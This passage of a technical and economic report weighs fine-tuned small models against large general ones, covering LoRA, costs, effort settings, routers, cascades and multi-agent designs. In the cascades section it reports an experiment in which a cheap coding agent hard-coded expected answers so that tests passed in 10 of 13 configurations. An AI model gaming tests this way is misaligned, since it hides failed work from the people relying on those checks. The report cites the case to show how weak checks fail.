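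The procedure also affected results in the tool-selection study. Given instructions and examples for the procedure that the small models had been trained on, Maverick scored only 10.1% on ToolBench, against 41.5% for the trained 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 30.6% with a procedure that let it search freely and reason without interruption. A large model that seems to need fine-tuning may partly need a different procedure, and a comparison that makes it follow a workflow designed for a small specialist will overstate the specialist's advantage.

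## What fine-tuning costs and when it pays

A specialised model is worth building only if it does its job well enough and saves more money than the company spends making and updating it. Training is often a small part of that spending, largely because LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. Preparing examples, testing the result and repeating the work when a better model appears are likely to cost more. The price of general models also keeps falling, so a saving that looks large when a project starts may disappear within a year.

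### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. As the model processes text, it multiplies lists of numbers by these matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix *W*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change to *W*, and replaced it with

*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

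Training leaves *W* fixed and adjusts only *B* and *A*. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, so their product *BA* is the same size as *W*. The developer chooses the rank *r*, which can be very small. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes *B*. In practice, a constant also scales *BA*.

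Hu and colleagues tried this on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. One of its matrices has 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, *B* and *A* together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers, about 1,500 times fewer. The reduction across the whole model was larger still, because they adapted only two matrices in each layer. The finished add-on, or *adapter*, took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. Storing a hundred specialised versions would take about 354 gigabytes with adapters and 35 terabytes without them.

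An adapter can learn less than full fine-tuning if the training data exceed its capacity. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tested this limit on Llama and Qwen models. Adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, provided they were applied to all the layers and not only to the attention matrices that Hu and colleagues had adapted. They learned less efficiently on larger datasets.

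In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information such training provides. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt yields one bit of information (right or wrong), the run yields about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million numbers. The company sells a fine-tuning service that uses LoRA, so the result suits its business, but the calculation is easy to check and makes the finding plausible.

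### Serving costs and idle hardware

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation to run as one with 7 billion. They also estimate that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), so a developer can add or correct a behaviour overnight.

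The serving estimate mostly reflects size, since an ordinary model with ten times the weights needs roughly ten times the computation. Mixture-of-experts models are different because they use only some of their weights on each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters that uses 17 billion on each token. That is about 2.4 times the computation of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, although the server needs enough memory for all 594 billion. Replacing a large model of this kind with a small specialist therefore reduces computation by much less than a factor of 10 to 30.

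Belcak and colleagues also discuss the objection that specialised models may leave hardware idle. A provider of a general model receives all kinds of requests from thousands of customers, which keeps its machines busy. A specialist handles one kind of request, often for one company, and its machine may be idle most of the day. The cost of a call is the machine's hourly cost divided by the number of calls it handles in that hour. A specialist that is ten times cheaper at full load therefore loses its advantage if it runs at a tenth of its capacity while the general model's machines are full. A company that runs its own models also has to set up the machines and pay people to maintain them, costs that simple comparisons often omit.

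Belcak and colleagues call this a valid view and say that "the jury is still out". They reply that newer software, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo, makes it easier to divide a cluster of machines among models as demand changes, and that infrastructure keeps getting cheaper to set up. Idle time can therefore shrink, but they give no figure for how busy machines running specialised models are in practice.

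All the LoRA adapters trained on one base model share its weights, *W*, so a server can multiply a whole batch of requests by *W* together and then add the small correction, *BA*, from each request's adapter. Hu and colleagues noted that a developer can merge *BA* into *W* in advance to avoid any extra delay, but a server then can't easily mix requests for different adapters in one batch. Widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang now keep the adapters separate and mix the requests.

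Amazon's post *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* gives an example of the savings from sharing a GPU. Five customers who each use 10% of a GPU can share one running at half capacity, instead of each having their own. A system can also use several adapters within a single answer. *MoLoRA* describes one that loads several specialised adapters and chooses among them for each token. With this system, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion on four reasoning tests.

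Sharing works only if the specialists have the same base model. Fin's nine models include some of very different sizes, so they could not all share one set of base weights. Someone building a network from scratch can avoid much of the idle-hardware problem by choosing one base for most of the specialists, but that base will be too large for some jobs or too small for others.

### The full bill

A company that fine-tunes a model pays for five things:

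- **Data.** Someone has to collect examples, remove personal details and discard bad answers. An agent's logs supply raw material cheaply, but they contain the general model's mistakes as well.
- **Training runs.** The first run is rarely the last, since developers compare base models, settings and versions of the data.
- **Evaluation.** The company needs a test for the job itself, and another for abilities that training may have damaged.
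- **Hosting.** The specialist needs its own machine or a place on a shared one, with staff to watch over it.
- **Repetition.** When the task changes or a better base model appears, the company has to do much of this again.

Training runs are cheap at current prices. Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, Tinker, charged $0.44 per million tokens to train Qwen3-8B from July 17, 2026, according to Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026). Belcak and colleagues suggest at most 100,000 examples, and one pass through that many would cost $88 if each had 2,000 tokens. Huynh, who writes for the cloud company Beam, estimates that for models this small, Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting the hardware directly. Thinking Machines Lab has since cut prices, according to its *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

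Larger models cost more to train, but still not much. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists a price of $1.50 per million tokens for training Inkling 2 Small on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, so the same 100,000 examples would cost $300 a pass. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to generate its attempts, at $1.00 per million tokens. A run the size of the mathematics experiment, with 320,000 attempts of perhaps 2,000 tokens each, would cost about $640 for generation and $960 for training.

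The labour may get cheaper too. According to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab had Inkling 2 Small fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its errors. The process took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced the smaller model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. The company chose this example, and a lower prediction error does not guarantee better work on a real job. Still, if agents can do most of this reliably, repeating a fine-tune will take people much less work.

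### Loss of other skills

Training a model on a narrow task can make it worse at others, because the same weights serve many skills. Adapters seem to reduce this damage but also to learn less. Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues on this trade-off, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Any damage from an adapter is also reversible, because *W* never changes and removing *BA* restores the original model exactly.

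How much the loss of general ability matters depends on the system's design. A specialist that only sorts requests into four categories can lose its ability to write poetry with no effect on its work. The loss matters more if a company uses one fine-tuned model for everything. Even a narrow specialist needs some general ability to follow its instructions, keep to the output format and handle unusual requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Testing the model only on its target task will miss both problems.

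Separate adapters limit interference between skills, as the experiment with an agent that switched adapters suggested. Better training methods may also help. Tinker offers a method from MIT researchers called self-distillation fine-tuning, which is intended for models that keep learning over time. It uses expert examples to guide the model as it learns from its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool-use accuracy from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Those figures measure only the new skill, not how much the model forgot.

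### What providers offer in December 2026

OpenAI is withdrawing from fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, the company closed its self-service platform to organisations that had never used it. On July 2 it stopped accepting new training jobs from customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

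Existing fine-tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on October 23. GPT-4.1 nano dates from April 2025, so even a customer who fine-tuned it immediately would have had only 18 months of use. OpenAI also plans to close its evaluation platform at the end of November, so some customers will have to move their tests as well.

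In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. The customer also pointed out that the choice of models had been limited for some time, since only GPT-4.1 models could be fine-tuned on examples and only o4-mini could be fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

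Businesses could still fine-tune other closed models after OpenAI's announcement. Tessl, which makes tools for AI coding, reported in 2026 that they could do so with Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Companies that want to fine-tune have a much wider choice among models with public weights. Tinker launched in 2025 with 14 models, has since added more than 20, and now offers models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers both training on examples and reinforcement learning for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. A company that holds its specialist's weights can run the model for as long as it likes, while a company that fine-tunes a closed model can use it only for as long as the provider allows. OpenAI's withdrawal has therefore made public weights more important to anyone planning a network of specialists.

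### A break-even example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $20,000 on fine-tuning, most of it on staff time. A call costs $0.010 on the general model and $0.001 on the specialist, so each call to the specialist saves $0.009. The company recovers the $20,000 after 20,000 / 0.009, or about 2.2 million calls.

That calculation assumes that prices stay constant. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

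If the general model's price falls at that rate, a call costs 0.010 / 13ᵗ dollars after *t* years. It reaches $0.001 when 13ᵗ = 10, which gives

*t* = ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.90 years,

or about 11 months. After that the specialist is the more expensive of the two. The average saving over those months is only about $0.0029 a call, so the company needs 6.9 million calls to recover $20,000 before the advantage ends. That is a pace of about 7.7 million calls a year, or one every four seconds.

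The result depends heavily on how fast prices fall, and estimates differ. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest, about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given score, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that tokens from a model of constant capability became only about 40% cheaper a year, and that prices did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. It was unclear whether the cost of a completed task fell over the period.

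| Fall in the general model's price | Specialist's advantage ends after | Calls a year needed to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 4.5 years | 1.5 million |
| 4.7-fold a year | 18 months | 4.6 million |
| 13-fold a year | 11 months | 7.7 million |
| 75-fold a year | 6 months | 12.9 million |

Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could do the work, while Zhu estimated how prices changed across the models on sale. A company that always moves to the cheapest adequate model will see prices fall at a rate closer to Roodman and Bye's estimate. But the calls that suit a small specialist are mostly simple, such as sorting requests, and general models have handled those well for years. If benchmark prices are a guide at all, the slower rate of 4.7-fold is probably a better guide for those calls than 13-fold.

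Small models get cheaper and better too. If the specialist's price also fell 13-fold a year, it would always cost a tenth as much as the general model. The saving per call would still shrink as both prices fell, and the company would need about 5.7 million calls a year to recover its money in the long run. Some of the fall in the specialist's price would come from better chips and software, which help an existing specialist. The rest would come from better small models, and the company would have to fine-tune again to use one.

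Better small models can also make fine-tuning unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. For routine calls, developers may therefore soon be able to use a newer small model instead of fine-tuning an older one. This supports the use of small models but weakens the case for paying to specialise them.

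The example also changes if the specialist runs on a dedicated server, which costs the same even when idle. At $2 an hour, another invented figure, the server costs $17,520 a year. With 7.7 million calls a year, that is $0.0023 a call, more than twice the assumed price. To bring its hosting cost down to $0.001 a call, the specialist would need about 17.5 million calls a year or would have to share a server with other adapters.

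The largest omission is quality. By Fin's own figures, its specialised model resolved two percentage points more of customers' issues than GPT-5.4 did. If each unresolved issue costs a company $5 in staff time (also invented), two points are worth $0.10 per conversation, ten times the cost of the general model's call in the example. A company would recover $20,000 after 200,000 conversations, even if the specialist cost as much to run as the general model. A specialist that was two points worse would lose money at the same rate. When mistakes are expensive, a small difference in quality therefore matters much more than the price of tokens.

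### The work of changing models

The example includes $20,000 to set up the specialist but nothing for moving to each cheaper general model, so it understates the cost of using general models. Zhu found that the list price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the fall in the price of a given level of capability therefore came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, and a company has to change models to benefit.

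*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Another 13% found that it took almost no effort. For 55%, the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% had to rework the application after performance fell, or went back to the old model.

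The survey didn't cover what the companies had to rework or whether their models were fine-tuned, so it can't show which design is easier to update. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that changing models can be difficult because engineers fit their software to the model they start with, and a new model "just maybe acts differently". He expected results to depend more on the software that gives a model its instructions and tools than on which leading model is used. Box now tests the model and that software together.

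Fine-tuning adds to this work because the training does not carry over to a new base model. In PayPal's internal tests of a shopping agent, fine-tuning improved a smaller, faster model, but not enough. The company later decided to fine-tune less because, according to its head of AI product, Ren Zhang, fine-tuning requires a specialist team and has to be repeated with every new model.

Replacing the model in a system built on one general model is a single project, but it affects every task at once. If the new model is better at nine tasks and worse at the tenth, the company has to rework the tenth, accept the worse performance, or keep the old model for that task and so run a small network. In a network of specialised models, developers can replace one part without changing the rest. But keeping every part current requires separate data, training and testing for each one, and a changed part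 may no longer work well with the parts that use its output.

A company can also choose not to update a specialist. If it holds the weights and the task stays the same, a better base model does not make the old specialist worse. In line with this reasoning, Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, uses smaller, fine-tuned models for repeated, well-defined jobs such as matching freelancers to clients' projects, and larger models for open-ended work.

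## One model with adaptive compute, or several models of different sizes

Upwork's practice is based on the assumption that a large model costs too much for simple, repeated work. Douglas suggested in 2024 that small models might matter less once a large model could use little computation on easy tasks and a lot on hard ones. Large models can now do this to some extent, by varying how much they write before they answer. But customers still pay the large model's price for every token it reads or writes, and the companies that make large models still sell smaller ones.

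### How one model spends more on a hard task

For each token, a language model does roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight it uses, plus some work that grows with the length of the context. This amount does not depend on how difficult the token is. A model that uses 20 billion weights does about 40 billion operations per token, whether it is finishing a stock phrase or producing the last digit of a long multiplication.

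Reasoning tokens get round this limit because each further pass can use the results of earlier ones. For instance, a model that first writes out the partial products of a long multiplication can use them to calculate the answer. Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *Route, Communicate, and Reason* that researchers have also designed models that use fewer layers on easy inputs.

An effort setting lets a developer or user influence how much reasoning the model writes, without changing its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels for that model, from low to max. These labels don't stand for fixed amounts of reasoning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe several changes in early 2026 to the thinking time behind ChatGPT's settings, one of them accidental, and warn that thinking time can't be directly compared between models.

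*GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) shows how much the setting can change the cost. Willison, a software developer, tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The table gives the cost of one drawing, in US cents, for OpenAI's two newest models. Astra, the larger model by price, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, against $2 and $10 for Sol.

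| Model | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.41 | 6.74 | 13.69 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 11.55 | 17.70 | 88.71 |

At those prices, Astra wrote about 2,900 tokens at high effort and 22,000 at max. Sol wrote about 2,400 at high effort, so most of the difference in cost at that setting came from the price per token. Sol at max effort cost more than Astra at high effort. One drawing per setting is only an illustration, but it shows that cost depends on both the model and the effort level.

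### Why every token's price still matters

For adaptive compute to make small models unnecessary, a large model has to be nearly as cheap as a small one on easy work. The cost of a step is

cost = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price).

An effort setting directly changes only how many tokens a model writes, but most of an agent's cost comes from the tokens it reads, because the program resends the whole history at every step. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites data from the company Vantage in which input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. If that is right, a large model that wrote nothing would still cost 85% as much, while a model with a quarter of the price per token would cost 25% as much for the same reading and writing.

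Providers charge much less for input that the model has recently processed. The discount reduces the input price per million tokens from $8 to $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra and from $2 to $0.10 for Sol, so Astra's input still costs four times as much as Sol's.

A large model can make up for a higher price per token by using fewer tokens. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. A model that costs four times as much per token as another is cheaper per task only if it uses less than a quarter of the tokens. Token use can differ by that much. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices, yet OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at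 Lower Cost* (2026). Fable's result excludes nine tasks that a fallback model handled.

With Astra and Sol, however, any saving in tokens doesn't seem to make up for Astra's higher price per token. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test made by Cognition, Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Since Astra's tokens cost only four times as much, it probably used at least as many of them as Sol did. For work like this, using the smaller model is better than turning down the large model's effort.

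### Model tiers with effort settings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models of several sizes and let customers adjust how much the larger ones reason. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work, while a third tier, Luna, is cheaper still. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives GPT-6 Luna's price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's price, and suggests it for routine extraction and summarising. If Luna reads and writes 5,000 tokens on a task, Astra would have to use only 50 to cost the same.

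Anthropic sells its Fable models as a more expensive tier above Opus, and has offered an effort setting since Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Google has sold Gemini in larger Pro and smaller Flash versions, and introduced a thinking-level setting with Gemini 3 in the same month. All three companies have therefore developed effort settings alongside model tiers.

Customers can partly trade model size for reasoning effort. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) advises ChatGPT users to start with the best model they can use at its lowest reasoning setting, and to raise the setting if the answer disappoints. This is Douglas's idea applied by hand. OpenAI sometimes does the opposite. In October 2026, it told some subscribers that a preset in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, might use GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Terra was the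 cheaper of the two in the GPT-5.6 generation, so here a smaller model that reasons more may replace a larger one that reasons less.

### Routers and cascades

A system with several models needs a way to choose which one does each task. A *router* reads the request and chooses a model before any work starts. In a *cascade*, a cheap model tries the task first, and a stronger model takes over if the result fails a check.

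Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per task and succeeds on 80% of tasks, while the strong model costs 10 and always succeeds. If the check is free and notices every failure, the average cost is

1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.

Using the strong model for everything would cost 10. More generally, if the cheap model costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the strong one costs *C*, the cascade saves money when *c* + (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *C*. This simplifies to

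*p* > *c* / *C*.

Here the cheap model has to succeed on more than 10% of tasks. At the GPT-6 prices for Luna and Astra, the threshold would be 1% if both models used the same number of tokens. Almost any cheap model would then be worth trying first, as long as someone or something noticed its failures and the extra delay didn't matter.

If the check misses a quarter of the cheap model's failures, and the cheap model fails on 20% of tasks, the system accepts a wrong result on 5% of all tasks. The average cost falls to 2.5 because fewer tasks reach the strong model, so a company that looked only at its bill would think the cascade had improved.

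| Arrangement | Average cost | Tasks that end wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | 10 | 0% |
| Cascade, every failure noticed | 3 | 0% |
| Cascade, a quarter of failures missed | 2.5 | 5% |
| Cascade, perfect check that costs 2 | 5 | 0% |
| Perfect router | 2.8 | 0% |

Whether the faulty cascade is worth using depends on the cost of a mistake. If each wrong result costs *L*, the total is 2.5 + 0.05*L*, which is less than 10 when *L* is below 150. *L* may well be below 150 for sorting emails, but it may not be for paying invoices.

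A perfect router would cost slightly less than a perfect cascade because it would never run a failed first attempt. But it would have to predict each task's difficulty from the request alone. A cascade can check an actual result, and in this example it costs only 0.2 more per task.

The check is often the weak part of a cascade. Mane, a software engineer, gave a cheap model a coding task designed so that an honest attempt would fail the test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using one family of models, the agent hard-coded the expected answer and the test passed. A cascade that relied on that test would have accepted all ten. Because of how the task was designed, this is not a failure rate for ordinary work, but it shows that a check can miss far more than a quarter of failures when the model can tamper with it.

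Mane recommends choosing models by the kind of work instead of its difficulty. If a developer can write the test for a step before the step runs, a cheap model can do it. If not, the step involves deciding what is correct and should go to a strong model. Under this rule, a 27-billion-parameter model on Mane's own machine came close to a leading model at making code changes that Mane had already described. A strong model then reviews the change, which is much shorter than the text the cheap model read to produce it. This is one engineer's experience, but the rule doesn't require predicting difficulty, which a router has to do. It can still go wrong when a step that looks mechanical requires a decision, such as which of two conflicting settings someone intended.

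Developers can also train the router. In Ghosh and Chakraborty's GRADE system, a small model either answers a question itself or passes it to several other models, most with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small learned components choose which models to use, which of them may read one another's results, and which results to discard. Training rewards correct answers and penalises passing easy questions to the other models.

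On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, GRADE scored 78.2% while using about 17 billion parameters per question on average. Qwen2.5, a single model from the same period with 72 billion parameters, scored 67.3%. GRADE took about 3 seconds on the easiest questions and 11 on the hardest, while Qwen2.5 took 31. On competition mathematics, GRADE scored 25.3%, slightly below the 27.2% of a rival system that used more computation.

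These results show that a trained router can get good value from small models, but not that it beats adaptive compute, because the 72-billion-parameter model was not trained to reason at length before answering. The router also depends on the particular models behind it. When Ghosh and Chakraborty replaced one without readjusting the system, accuracy dropped to 60.1%. Readjusting it with 64 sample questions avoided most of the loss, and accuracy then recovered almost fully as the system answered more questions.

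### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI tried routing on a much larger scale when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT's new router chose between a model that answered quickly and one that reasoned first. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the request, the tools the request needed, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behaviour. Once users reached their usage limits, it sent their requests to smaller versions of the models.

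Many users disliked the result. OpenAI soon brought back the older GPT-4o for some subscribers and said it had fixed faults in the routing (Fortune, 2025). Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of the sales software company FirstQuadrant, told Fortune: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI also let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most people to stay with the automatic one.

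The router got more people to use reasoning. According to The Decoder, Altman said shortly after the launch that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Even so, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan on December 11, 2025. It told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. On September 14, 2026, it also removed it for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes.

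Subscription plans and manual controls have replaced the router. The plan largely determines which model a user gets, and the user chooses how much reasoning it does. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for the amount of reasoning, and free users a "Think" button for harder questions. Since October, free and Go users have had GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats, while most paying users have had GPT-6 Sol. Pro users who choose the highest reasoning option get GPT-6 Astra.

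This history is only moderate evidence against routers. OpenAI published no figures on how often its router chose wrongly, and some of the anger was about losing a familiar model. Someone chatting may prefer a fast answer to a slightly better one, while a company running an agent overnight may not. An agent has no user to move a slider before every step, so its developers still need a way to decide how much compute to use on each step.

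### A small model that asks for help

In Cognition's trials of a small coding model that could consult a stronger one, which Yan calls a "smart friend", the small model made this decision itself. The first small model, SWE-1.5, wrote about 950 tokens a second. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 advising it on planning, it closed a small part of the quality gap between them while staying fast and cheap.

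SWE-1.5 was poor at deciding when to call the strong model, which limited the design. Its successor, SWE-1.6, was noticeably better but still not good enough for Cognition. The problem resembles that of a cascade with a poor check, because work that the small model wrongly rates as going well never reaches the strong one.

Cognition found several partial remedies:

- The small model can make at least one call to the strong model on every task, so that the strong model can look for difficulties it missed.
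- Fixed rules can require a call in certain situations, such as when two sets of code changes conflict.
- The small model can send its whole history and ask a broad question, such as what to do next, instead of selecting the facts itself.
- If the small model hasn't read an important file, the strong model can tell it to read the file and ask again, instead of guessing at the contents.

Sending the strong model the whole history reduces the saving, because it can't reuse the small model's stored calculations and has to process all the text itself. At GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price, reading a history of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents before the model writes any advice. A few such consultations could cost more than the rest of the task.

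In the pairing of Claude and GPT models that helped with the hardest problems, neither model is much weaker than the other, so the main decision is which one is better at the current part of the job. One may be better at debugging, for instance, and the other at writing tests or interpreting images. Yan gives no scores for any of these trials, so the size of the gains is unknown. Using two expensive models also does little to reduce costs.

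At about the same time, Anthropic began testing a similar feature that lets its smaller models call its larger ones. As in Cognition's design, the weaker model decides when to call the stronger one. But Anthropic makes both models and could train them to work together, while Cognition could train only its own. Yan thinks the remaining difficulty is a training problem and expects strong models to get better at advising weaker ones. The more common arrangement avoids this difficulty by putting the strong model in charge and having it delegate simple work to smaller ones.

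### When the more expensive model did worse

All of these designs assume that the expensive model is at least as good as the cheap one at every task. *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (Teo, World Economic Forum, August 2026) describes a test in which this assumption was wrong. For a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Teo and a co-author built a system of agents to find and resolve errors in supplier invoices. They worked with a company that handles more than $75 billion of invoices a year, and ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

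The most expensive combination, which used the strongest reasoning model and a premium model for reading documents, resolved 91% of the 44 invoices without human help. A budget combination resolved 95%, and one using mid-priced models resolved all of them. All the failures were in detecting duplicate invoices, where the model had to apply five competing rules. According to Teo, the strongest model hesitated over borderline matches that a simpler model flagged.

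The best and worst combinations differed by four invoices. If two equally reliable systems got different results on four invoices, all four would favour the same system about one time in eight. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small. The article also doesn't name the models or give their effort settings, and a lower setting or clearer rules might have prevented the hesitation. The result is weak evidence that stronger models are worse at routine work, but it is a good reason to test cheaper models on the actual job.

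The team also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor could send work back for another attempt. With the supervisor, the system was slower and used more computation but resolved the same invoices. Teo notes that all the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and that second attempts might help more with ambiguous ones.

The team also tried mixing models, keeping the premium reasoning model but using a cheaper one to read the documents. Computation per invoice rose by about 68%, because the cheaper reader produced messier text that the reasoning model had to clean up before it could start on the invoice. A developer who compared only the prices of the two readers would have expected a saving.

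## Whether one model can take in the whole job

A single model that reads a job's documents itself avoids handovers like the one that raised costs in Teo's invoice test. This is much of the appeal of Patel's idea that one model could do the work of a firm.

Patel reasoned that people specialise because no one can hold a whole codebase in mind, while a model can read all of it. Companies also hold meetings and write documents to keep the separate parts consistent, and a single model would need fewer of them. In the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Douglas said that long context basically solved the "onboarding problem", the time a newcomer needs to learn how things work. Giving a model millions of tokens of a codebase improved its next-token predictions as much as a huge increase in model size normally would. In another test, a model given material on an obscure human language in its context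 learned the language better than a human expert could in a couple of months.

Patel's reasoning holds in practice only if the whole job fits in the context window, the model uses all of it well, and reading it at every step is affordable. The argument also omits other reasons for dividing work. Ten agents can finish sooner than one, and employees know many things that nobody has written down, a problem the economist Friedrich Hayek described for whole economies.

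### What a handover can lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the case for one reader into mathematical form. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a task, *C* the full context, and *M* the messages that agents pass to one another. The agents write *M* from *C*, so *M* = *g*(*C*), where *g* stands for whatever selecting and summarising they do. The *mutual information* *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much reading *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. By a standard theorem called the data processing inequality,

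*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

In other words, nobody can add information about the answer to a text just by summarising or rewriting it.

Suppose a company sends each invoice to one of four offices, all equally likely. The right office depends on whether the supplier is domestic or foreign and whether the amount is above a limit. An agent that reads the file learns both facts, each worth one bit of information, and always picks the right office. If that agent instead tells a second agent only that the supplier is foreign, the second agent has one bit, so it has to guess between two offices and is right half the time. If the message had also included the amount, the second agent would have had all the information it needed. The inequality means that a handover cannot add information, but it does not mean that a handover must lose any.

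The lowest possible error rate for a reader of the full context *C* is therefore no higher than for a reader of the message *M*. A reader of *C* can write the same message the first agent would have written, then answer as the second agent would.

This reasoning assumes that *M* comes only from *C*. An agent that searches the web or runs a test can report something that was not in *C*, and a specialised model's weights may hold knowledge that *C* lacks. The inequality therefore doesn't count against specialists that know more. The inequality also assumes that readers can do any amount of calculation. If *C* contains a very large number and *M* lists its prime factors, *M* adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it saves the next agent a very long calculation.

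Tran and Kiela concentrate on another way real models differ from ideal readers, which is that they don't use everything in their context. They write *C̃*ₐ for what a model effectively gets from *C*, where a higher *α* means a worse reading. The theorem guarantees that *C* contains at least as much information as *M*, but not that *C̃*ₐ does. If a single model loses more information by reading poorly than a team loses in its handovers, the team can do better.

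### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela tested the theory on two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose answers require several linked facts. From MuSiQue they took only the questions that need four. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In each comparison, the single agent and the team had the same limit on reasoning tokens, which a team had to share among its members. The five kinds of team were:

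- **Sequential.** A planner splits the question into steps, and agents carry them out in order, each reading the earlier results.
- **Subtasks.** A planner splits the question into independent parts, which agents answer at the same time.
- **Roles.** Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- **Debate.** Two agents answer separately and then criticise each other's answers.
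- **Ensemble.** Several agents answer separately, and a judge picks the best answer.

In every design except the ensemble, one more agent produces the final answer from the others' work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both tests and all four models.

| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
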